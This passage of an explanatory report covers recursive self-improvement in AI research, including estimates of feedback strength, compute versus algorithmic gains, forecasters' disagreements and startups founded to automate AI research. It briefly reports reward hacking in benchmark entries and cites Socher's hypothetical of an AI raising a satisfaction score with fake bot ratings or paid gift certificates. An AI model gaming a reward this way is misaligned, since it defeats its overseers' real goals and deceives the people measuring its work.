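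Fast progress isn't evidence that the reproduction number is above one. More chips and staff speed up each round of development without changing whether gains compound, and a system that has only just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a number above or below one. Even above one, speed is limited, because an extra gain can at most multiply by the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, it can grow by no more than 44% a year. As an approach runs out of possible improvements, σ rises and the number falls below one again, unless somebody finds a new approach.

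Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements compound across the pair, although neither company could sustain them alone.

Burtsev's scenarios show that the timing depends heavily on quantities nobody has measured. Without feedback, his model reaches a chosen level of human-like general ability in 24 years and a chosen level of superintelligence 72 years later. With weak feedback that never crosses the threshold, the first level arrives about 2.7 years earlier. With the strongest feedback he considers, the first level arrives in 4.5 years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. Burtsev picked these strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the scenarios are not forecasts.

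By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI had sped up their work, they estimated that the actual increase had been around 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. Over 14 points, about what the frontier gains in a year, 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold increase in productivity and 15% to a sevenfold one. The effect was therefore well below the threshold, and perhaps further below it than they calculated, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

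### Whether progress comes from ideas or compute

A feedback loop that improves only algorithms would have less effect on progress if most recent gains came from using more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the trend in capability with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

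Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If gains from compute and algorithms multiply, a sixfold gain a year from algorithms accounts for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. An older estimate of threefold gives 44%. Under either estimate, algorithms and compute have contributed about equally.

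Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely with what researchers measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at text prediction has fallen about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the models that reached an existing level of capability with the least compute so far, and includes improvements in post-training. Repeating what another developer has already done may be much easier than advancing the frontier, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast new capabilities will arrive.

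Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that better algorithms account for much of the improvement in its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more. If they overestimated training compute by more for recent models than for older ones, they also attributed too much of the improvement to compute, and Anthropic's algorithms have improved faster than public estimates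 imply. But Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models, so it doesn't show how much compute the largest ones used.

Many of the gains came after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, without a comparable speed-up in its models' capabilities. Researchers disagree about why. If AI is mainly improving the part of training that is easiest to measure, this could be an early case of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

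Research can need a lot of compute even when training runs are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. A company could try thousands of inefficient recipes before discovering a very efficient one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic also describes compute as an important foundation of AI research, but he expects AI's own work on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much.

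METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The calculation uses Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, research would go twice as fast if both inputs doubled, but only about 1.5 times as fast if labour alone doubled. Anthropic hasn't published how much its research compute grew, so the correction is plausible but unmeasured. It matters for the feedback loop because a gain that depended on extra chips won't recur if the supply of chips stops growing.

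Some algorithmic gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. An estimate that compares models several years apart would attribute the whole gain to better algorithms, although part of it would not have appeared if compute had stayed fixed. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it has little effect on companies' own figures, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, when compute has hardly changed. That is a guess about private practice, and it doesn't resolve the problem for public estimates that cover longer periods.

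### Why forecasters disagree

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 falls within the period of Patel's newer forecast.

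Patel's main reason is mathematics. In three years, models went from adding unreliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that trains better models, whether or not anyone can explain it. Patel also cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If useful combinations of known ideas remain untried, a persistent system that knows the whole literature should find many of them.

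The comparison is persuasive about finding ideas but weaker about testing them. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, but testing a training recipe takes chips and time and gives noisy results. Patel also does not think that today's systems can do everything people do at work. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 therefore depends on automated research overcoming such weaknesses quickly.

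Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback is strong enough. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives such an explosion before 2029 a chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

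Erdil doesn't dispute that AI is improving quickly, and expects systems by next year that can beat any video game on the Steam store. But Erdil doubts that better AI can keep extracting much more progress from fixed compute and roughly fixed data, through many factors of ten, before the gains run out. Erdil was also the lead author of the work that put the returns for software at about 1.25, which leaves little margin above 1. If compute is fixed and experiments get no cheaper, labour's weight in research would have to exceed 0.8 for each doubling to take less time than the last, and even Redwood's 0.55 is well below that.

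Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Erdil questions whether the gains do compound, and METR's measurement can't establish that they do. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% against a required 15% is the best public evidence on this question, and it supports Erdil's position as of mid-2026. It gives much less support to a date as late as 2040, because the figure was already rising and a few more generations of models could close the gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

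## Which startups were founded on self-improvement, and who joined them

Since 2025, some well-known researchers have left Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to start companies that plan to have AI do AI research, though nobody has settled whether the gains from automated research compound. Some of these companies could succeed even if Erdil is right. A startup that sells research tools can do well even if every gain is a one-off, but one that hopes to overtake much larger rivals probably needs its gains to compound.

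### Which companies count

This section covers companies that started in 2025 or later and say that having AI improve AI research is their main method or product. It excludes Sakana AI and Weco AI, which worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², because they are older. Inclusion depends on a company's stated aims and is not evidence that it has achieved them.

Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, clearly qualifies as a startup founded on self-improvement. It describes its product as AI that "conducts experiments on how to safely improve itself" in the announcement of its cloud contract (Amazon, 2026). Mirendil qualifies because it plans to sell a system that does an AI researcher's work. Discovery Loop eventually wants to work on medicines and solar energy, but its agents are starting with the company's own machine-learning work, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery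 Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Core Automation counts as a self-improvement startup, though the case is less clear-cut. Axios (2026) calls it a developer of continual-learning models, which keep learning after their release. But The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that its stated goal is "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research.

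Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company with an almost identical name, is a doubtful inclusion because it uses AI to design chips, which isn't AI research in the usual sense. It is included because chips are needed to make AI, and because Lightspeed, an investor, describes the company in its profile *Ricursive Intelligence* as "building self-improving systems, starting with chip design". Ineffable Intelligence narrowly misses inclusion because its stated main method is reinforcement learning.

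| Company | Founders and where they came from | Started | Money raised and valuation | Staff | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Eight, including Socher (You.com), Tian (Meta), Rocktäschel (Google DeepMind), Tobin (OpenAI) and Clune (University of British Columbia) | Around the start of 2026 | $650 million at $4.65 billion | About 25 (July 2026) | Passes |
| Discovery Loop | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le (Google) | August 2026 | $1.2 billion, valuation undisclosed | 43 (December 2026) | Passes |
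| Mirendil | Neyshabur and Mehta (Anthropic) | After December 2025 | $200 million at $1 billion | About 20 (June 2026) | Passes |
| Core Automation | Tworek (OpenAI) | 2026 | $100 million at $1 billion | – | Passes, less clearly |
| Ricursive | Goldie and Mirhoseini (Google) | 2025 | $335 million at $4 billion | Under 10 (January 2026) | Doubtful, included |
| Ineffable | Silver (Google DeepMind), with six later "cofounders" | November 2025 | $1.1 billion at $5 billion | – | Narrowly fails |

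Most new AI laboratories clearly fail the rule. Flapping Airplanes, for example, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation with a couple of dozen staff and no product, but it plans for human researchers to find ways to train models on less data. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a June analysis that counted more than 40 such research-first startups, with over $40 billion raised since 2024. The companies that pass the rule had raised about $1.3 billion by the end of June, roughly 3% of that total. Discovery Loop's round has since nearly doubled the amount they have raised, to about $2.5 billion.

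A looser rule for what counts gives a much larger total. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026) (roughly, "20 billion yuan in half a year"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put investment in RSI at more than $5 billion between January and October, including Ineffable's $1.1 billion.

### Open-ended search at Recursive

Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, also runs the search company You.com and used to lead AI research at Salesforce. Yuandong Tian directed research at Meta, where he worked on reinforcement learning and using AI to guide optimisation. Tim Rocktäschel was a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and is a professor at University College London. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists the other founders as Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Tim Shi, Jeff Clune and Alexey Dosovitskiy, who co-wrote the paper behind a widely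 used design for image models.

A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, describes founders Tobin, Clune and Shi as all from OpenAI, but Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. The article also says that Recursive hired Peter Norvig, a former Google research director and textbook author, while The Next Web calls him an adviser.

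The company's method follows most directly from Clune's speciality, open-ended search. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, explains that an ordinary algorithm stops once it has solved its problem, while an open-ended one looks for a harder problem each time and learns from every attempt. Clune co-wrote the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used an archive of earlier agents for this kind of search. Four Recursive employees also worked on that paper, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, the company's lead investor.

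Recursive's own system applies the same idea to training code. It proposes a change, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Zhang and colleagues had left changes to training code for later work, so this is a real extension. But the system's first published tests changed the training of small models, not of the models that the system itself runs on. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives these results:

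| Test | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Error in predicting text after five minutes of training on one graphics processor, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time needed to reach a fixed level of error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 kernels, with 1.0 as the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

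Recursive compared its results with public records and published its code, which is more than most startups of this kind do. The NanoChat record came from a volunteer project in which several dozen people pooled the work of hundreds of agents. Recursive removed minor reward hacks from the volunteers' solution and averaged its score over ten random seeds, so the baseline seems fair, though the two sides may have spent very different amounts on the search.

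In a second NanoChat run, the system started from a plain, untuned model instead of code that people had already tuned well, and it reduced the error from 1.059 to 0.9344. That just beats the volunteers but is 0.0235 worse than the system's result from the tuned code. The human tuning therefore seems to have improved the first run's result by almost as much as the system's whole lead over the volunteers in that run, which was 0.0263. Recursive acknowledges that its underlying models may already have learned many of the public techniques, so the second run doesn't prove that the system discovered them.

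The improvement in the speedrun was 2.8%. When Recursive announced its Amazon contract, Socher said that the system "can outperform years of human optimization". It did beat a record that people had spent two years lowering, but anyone who enters the speedrun can build on earlier entries, so this is a much smaller achievement than doing the two years of work. The kernel result may not hold in practice, because Weco's tests showed that a kernel that is fast in isolation can lose its advantage in real training code. Recursive says that it checks for reward hacking, but a trial inside a training run would be more convincing.

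None of the three tests was recursive, since each improved a separate piece of code instead of the system doing the research. In a July talk, Socher (2026, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*) made much the same distinction between genuinely self-improving systems and short optimisation runs on tasks like NanoChat.

Flint, a coding model Recursive released later, is a more practical test. It has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token, so it can run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The company says Flint beats other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several coding benchmarks. It also says its automated research system, the "Eureka Machine", helped develop nearly every part of the work, from the data to the software that runs the finished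 model.

Flint shows that Recursive can make a competitive small model, which was not obvious when the company had only benchmark records to show. It is unclear how much the Eureka Machine contributed, because "helped develop" could mean anything from writing routine code to choosing the training recipe. Measuring its contribution would require a similar team to build a similar model without it. There is also no evidence yet that building Flint made the Eureka Machine better at building the next model.

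Recursive spends more on computing than on people. Its contract with Amazon is worth $410 million over several years, which is almost two-thirds of the $650 million it raised and about $16 million for each of its roughly 25 employees. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company calls this the smallest such deal it will sign, and that Socher told TechCrunch it cares less about headcount than about "agent count". The spending fits a view that research labour will soon be cheap and computing scarce. It will also make it hard to credit any success to better research methods unless Recursive reports how much computing each result took.

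People still control important parts of the process, so the loop is not closed. Socher said in December that "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the company's AI improves (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). He also gave an example of why rewards are hard to choose. An AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score could create a million bots to call the service line and leave perfect ratings. If the ratings had to come from real customers, it could give out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call.

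### Architecture search and infrastructure at Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop has the best-known founders. Jeff Dean joined Google in 1999, co-founded the Google Brain research team and became the company's chief scientist, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Sanjay Ghemawat was a senior engineer at Google, and Oriol Vinyals co-led Gemini. Quoc Le co-wrote the 2016 paper on architecture search, in which one network learned to design others.

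Le's early system could only choose from network parts that people had written, and its designs couldn't help with the next search. Discovery Loop lets its agents change much more, including its models and the infrastructure that runs the experiments. A better scheduler, for instance, would let the agents run more experiments on the same machines, so even a modest improvement can help with the next round.

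Dean and Ghemawat's experience matters most for the infrastructure. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes how the team built its own version control, file system, cluster scheduler and coding harness within days of the launch. Dean says these tools give the company complete control over how agents write code and when and where experiments run. They should also give it an unusually full record of what its agents tried, which would be valuable if the company ever published the results.

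The company has published two numbers so far. Dean writes that it has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve its models, its infrastructure and pieces of future projects. Like the number of experiments at OpenAI, this measures activity. It works out to roughly one loop a day since August for each of the company's 43 employees, but Dean doesn't define a loop, so it's hard to tell whether that is a lot or a little.

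If a loop is one proposed change and its test, 5,000 loops would yield roughly 350 improvements, many of them small, at the rate of AIDE², which accepted seven of its 99 proposals. If a loop is a complete search like Weco's eight-day run, 5,000 loops would involve about half a million proposals. The figure would be more informative if the company said how many loops produced a change it kept, how it tested those changes, and whether later loops succeeded more often than earlier ones.

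The second number is harder to accept. Dean says that "based on various metrics" the company is at least ten times as productive per person "as what we have seen elsewhere". He doesn't name the metrics or say which companies he is comparing it with. If AI were responsible for the whole difference, it would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, because by Amdahl's law the rest would otherwise take more than a tenth of the original time. But AI is unlikely to be the only cause. The company picked its staff after thousands of applications and more than 400 interviews. It also has no old code to maintain and no billions of users to serve, so a small team there could get more done than a similar team at Google with the same agents.

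Investors have backed Discovery Loop anyway. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the $1.2 billion round, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also took part. Discovery Loop didn't disclose the valuation, but Stanciuc cites an August Business Insider report that put it at around $10 billion. In October, Huxiu reported that the company was already seeking another round at $50 billion. The company says it has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies, whose experience might eventually provide an outside check.

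### Mirendil and Core Automation

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, the founders of Mirendil, met at Google in 2019. Neyshabur spent more than five years at Alphabet and co-led research on reasoning for Gemini. The two moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. At Anthropic, Mehta built the first version of an internal platform for AI research, at times working alone, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Mirendil is the clearest example of a founder rebuilding a large lab's internal tool to sell it.

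Mirendil's system is supposed to design experiments, search for good settings, evaluate models and run the next round of training. Neyshabur describes the purpose as "AI for AI for science". For example, a university biology group without machine-learning staff could use the platform to build a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease. Recursive and Discovery Loop mainly use automated research on their own systems, whereas Mirendil intends to let customers use it on theirs.

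Mirendil's commercial argument depends on what the large AI companies won't sell. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that such terms are standard and help keep frontier AI away from foreign adversaries. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Mirendil's $200 million round, thinks an independent company has to offer what the large companies won't. That seems right for customers who want to train their own competing models, but a biology group predicting disease isn't competing with Anthropic and may be able to use Claude for much of the same work.

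Mirendil had no product when it raised the money, but it promised a model and a product within months. It claims that its platform will do in days what takes the large laboratories months. There is no published trial of that claim. A useful trial would give the platform and a group of specialists the same scientific problem, data and budget, then compare their models on data neither had seen. Huxiu reported that by October Mirendil was in talks at a valuation of $5 billion, five times the June figure, and that the startups in this field still had no products.

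Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. Huxiu credits him with work on GPT-4 and on the reasoning models o1 and o3. His new company is looking for learning algorithms beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than the transformer. It also wants automation to let small teams with capable agents do what used to take a whole organisation. These goals could succeed or fail separately, since agents could speed up the company's work without finding a better learning algorithm.

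Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that the company raised $100 million in its first round, at a $1 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel, and that by May it was discussing another round at about $4 billion. In August, Axios found a regulatory filing for up to $500 million. Axios also reports that the company has recruited from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Tworek's view of automated research is more restrained than the company's slogan. "There is no way to outsource your understanding," he said in an interview for AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*. This suggests a laboratory where agents write the code and run the experiments but people still have to know why something works, which is highly automated but not a closed loop by the definitions used here.

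### Chip layout at Ricursive

At Google, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led AlphaChip, a system that used reinforcement learning to decide where each block of circuitry goes on a chip. The system contributed to four generations of Google's AI chips and cut this step, called floorplanning, from months to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, so it has an incentive to present the achievement favorably.

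In the proposed feedback loop, better AI designs better chips, which train better AI. "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us," Goldie told the New York Times, in an article reprinted as The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026). If it worked, this loop would relax the limit on compute that stops many software-only loops from speeding up, but it would be slower than they are. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months, before manufacturing begins.

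Faster floorplanning alone does little about this. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including three for floorplanning. Cutting those three months to a few hours leaves 21 months, so the whole project goes only 1.14 times as fast. Ricursive proposes to compress the process from years to weeks, which means automating almost every other step as well. Converge Digest's *Ricursive Intelligence Aims to Accelerate Semiconductor Design* reports that the company is building a platform for the entire process.

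Cost savings have a similar limit. Designing a chip for the 3-nanometre manufacturing process costs $600 million to $650 million, and Sequoia puts human labour at roughly 50% to 70% of design costs. Eliminating all of that labour would cut the cost of a design by a factor of 2 to 3.3. A product that did this would be very valuable, and many companies that can't afford their own chips today might buy it. But the improvement is much smaller than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests, though AI that also found better designs could add to it.

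Ricursive Intelligence raised $35 million at a $750 million valuation when it launched in late 2025. Less than two months later it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding*, 2026). It had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. Peddie adds that critics think self-improvement has so far worked only for narrow tasks. The case for Ricursive therefore rests on its founders' work at Google, where they had Google's chip designers and data. The first good test of Ricursive will be a finished chip, with a record of how long it took to design and how it compares with one that engineers designed using ordinary tools.

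### Learned training algorithms at Ineffable

David Silver left DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026, after a sabbatical. He was one of DeepMind's first employees and helped create AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaZero, which mastered several games from the rules alone. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reports that Silver wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence" through reinforcement learning, so that the system isn't limited by what people already know.

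A system can learn endlessly without improving AI research. AlphaZero got better at chess by playing against itself, but people had written its learning rule, and that rule stayed the same however well it played. If Ineffable builds a far more general version of AlphaZero, that system might be extremely capable without any recursive self-improvement.

One of Silver's recruits, Junhyuk Oh, makes Ineffable harder to classify. In September, the company added six people whom it calls cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver: Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Chris Apps. Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at the company, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. In that approach, a search finds the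 learning rule itself. A better rule can then train a more capable system, which might help find a better rule. This is much closer to self-improvement than playing more games is.

Kahn takes Oh's arrival as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its research. The inference is reasonable, but it is a journalist's and the company declined to comment, so the count excludes Ineffable. The company would qualify if it named automated research as its main method. Because it is larger than most of the companies that do qualify, the totals below are shown with and without it.

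### The Chinese startups

Huxiu describes four Chinese startups that work on RSI. Their founders mostly come from universities, so they add companies to the field without adding departures from large laboratories. (The English forms of their names here are transliterations.)

Chaoyan (超衍智能) started in June 2026 under Yongchao Chen, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University. It raised nearly 400 million yuan, or about $60 million, in three months. It wants to build the ability to make discoveries into the base model instead of adding agents to an existing general model. If that works, its system would improve something more fundamental than the harnesses in AIDE², but the company would also have to pay the full cost of training models.

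Ziming Liu, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, founded Yuanhuan (元环智能), which grew out of a Shanghai research institute. Liu was first author on the paper about KAN, a neural network design that places its learned functions differently from the usual design. The company is building systems that propose their own hypotheses and design experiments to test them. It raised an undisclosed amount in its first round in August. A third startup, Xingzhou Wujie (星舟无界), raised money in April for what it calls "co-evolving" RSI, in which the system improves while it works on real scientific and engineering tasks.

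Tianxiang Sun founded Rixingji (日行迹智能). He has a doctorate from Fudan University and was a core developer of MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot. The company raised tens of millions of yuan in July 2025. A year later, Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, paid 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in a deal that Huxiu describes as both an acquisition and an investment.

The four descriptions cover aims and money but include no measured results, so these companies can't yet be ranked against Recursive. Huxiu considers the RSI work of China's large companies more solid than similar work overseas, because they are testing the idea in their own engineering systems. Tencent released a research agent in July that it says can improve itself recursively, and Xiaomi released a family of models in September as a "key step" towards RSI. Huxiu is still right that no company anywhere has completed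 the loop. Its remark that Recursive had no verifiable results was already out of date in October, because Recursive had published code from its benchmark runs in June.

### Counting moves in both directions

The most defensible count includes only founders whose last main job, according to press and company accounts, was at a large AI laboratory. At Recursive, that includes Tian, Rocktäschel and Tobin, but not Socher, who ran a smaller company, or Clune and Shi, who had other jobs after OpenAI. The count also includes all the founders of Discovery Loop and Ricursive (from Google), Mirendil's two founders (from Anthropic) and Tworek (from OpenAI).

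| Laboratory they left | Founders of the five companies that pass | Including Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 17 |

Including everyone who ever worked at a large laboratory would add at least Clune, Shi and Shayan Salehian, an early member of xAI who belongs to Mirendil's founding group, and bring the total for the five companies to at least 15. The table also leaves out ordinary employees. Mirendil's staff of about 20 came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the company hasn't published a list showing who moved directly. Recursive, Discovery Loop, Mirendil and Ricursive together employ only about a hundred people, based on their last reported sizes.

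Publicly known moves back to large companies are much rarer. No founder in the table is known to have returned to a large laboratory by early December 2026, so the net figure equals the gross figure, at 12, or 17 with Ineffable. The closest case is Baidu's deal for Rixingji, but Sun had come from a university, so the deal did not reverse an earlier departure. If Sun now works for Baidu and that counts as a gain for the large companies, the net figures fall to 11 and 16.

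Large companies also still attract people who specialise in this work. Zitong Yang was one of the lead researchers on *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a Stanford project that built a system to implement hundreds of model-generated research ideas and run them in parallel. Yang finished a doctorate on self-improving AI in March and told Schlak in June that he was about to join OpenAI. In China, Fuli Luo went from DeepSeek to Xiaomi and led the work on the models that Xiaomi presents as a step towards RSI.

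The count of returns is probably too low. A startup with famous founders announces its launch and funding, but a researcher who goes back to Google after six months may only update an online profile. Most of these companies are also less than a year old and have plenty of money left, so their founders have had little reason to leave. A better net count would follow every early employee for two or three years and include people who joined a startup that a large company later bought.

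## What the departures say about how soon self-improvement will come

Some of the founders who left large laboratories had seen research that outsiders hadn't. Harsh Mehta of Mirendil, for example, had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research. Their decisions to leave may have been influenced by knowing that self-improvement was close. But people also leave large companies when nothing dramatic is about to happen, so the departures are evidence that self-improvement is close only to the extent that they would have been less likely if it weren't.

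### How far a wave of departures should move an estimate

Suppose "near" means that a company will close the loop on a frontier model within three years, and that someone starts by giving this a 20% chance. Suppose also that a wave of departures like the recent one is 80% likely if self-improvement is near and 50% likely if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative. In 100 imaginary worlds, self-improvement is near in 20, and 16 of those have the wave. It is not near in the other 80, but 40 of those have the wave too. So:

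chance that it is near, given the wave = 16 / (16 + 40) ≈ 29%

The answer depends heavily on how likely the wave would have been anyway:

| Chance of the wave if self-improvement is not near | Chance that it is near, once the wave has happened |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 65% | 24% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 67% |

For the departures to make near self-improvement more likely than not, the chance of seeing them otherwise would have to be below 20%.

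Updating once for each person would also be a mistake, because the founders influenced each other. If the 12 founders in the stricter count were independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the wave in this example, the probability would jump from 20% to nearly 99%. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, describes how Oriol Vinyals joined Google 13 years ago after a short email exchange with Jeff Dean. Vinyals's farewell note said that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap". The four founders of Discovery Loop had come up with the idea only weeks before, so their choices were probably closer to one decision than four. All the founders also faced the same investors, who were unusually keen to fund AI researchers.

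### Reasons to leave that need no short timeline

AI companies received about $202 billion in venture funding in 2025, close to half of the world's total, according to The Next Web. Investors put $650 million into Recursive before it had a product. In *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026) (roughly, "Yuandong Tian joins the RSI lab"), an interview published by Huxiu, Tian explained that the best investors look mainly at the people, because AI changes so fast that a plan can be out of date in two months.

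If investors care more about founders than their plans, a well-known researcher can raise money for almost any plausible idea. Most of the recent research startups are pursuing ideas other than self-improvement, and companies founded on self-improvement had received only about 3% of the money raised by the end of June. This suggests that there would have been a wave of departures even without interest in self-improvement. Founders' choice to work on self-improvement is therefore better evidence of how soon it will come than their decision to leave, although investors' current preferences may also have influenced that choice.

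Ownership mattered to Tian too. Several other startups had approached him, often offering to make him head of AI or head of research, but he told the interviewer that he would rather be a co-founder if he joined one. He also writes novels and said he wanted to experience a different kind of life. Meta had laid him off in October 2025, so his departure isn't evidence of what he knew.

One of Tian's reasons does depend on AI progress. He expects large companies to need fewer and fewer engineers over the next three to five years, and compares people who move between them to fish jumping between shrinking pools. But this forecast is about ordinary engineering jobs, and it could come true even if AI never builds its own successor.

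Jerry Tworek of Core Automation left OpenAI mainly over the choice of research method. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he told colleagues he wanted to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI". According to Ars Technica's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, OpenAI had refused his requests for more computing power and staff, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to continue with the existing design of language models. Tworek thinks AGI could arrive by 2029, but his dispute with OpenAI did not depend on that forecast.

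David Silver of Ineffable had a similar reason. In a podcast recorded while he was still at DeepMind, he argued that going beyond human knowledge would need "a different type of method". Kahn reports that Silver also told friends he hoped to recover the "awe and wonder" of working on the field's hardest questions.

At his first public appearance after leaving Google, Dean was asked what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside it. According to the Chinese report *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026), he began with focus, because everyone in a small company can work on the same thing. He added that a small team with enough money can now rent the computing power that only a company like Google used to have. Both advantages make a startup that automates research more practical, whether or not self-improvement is near.

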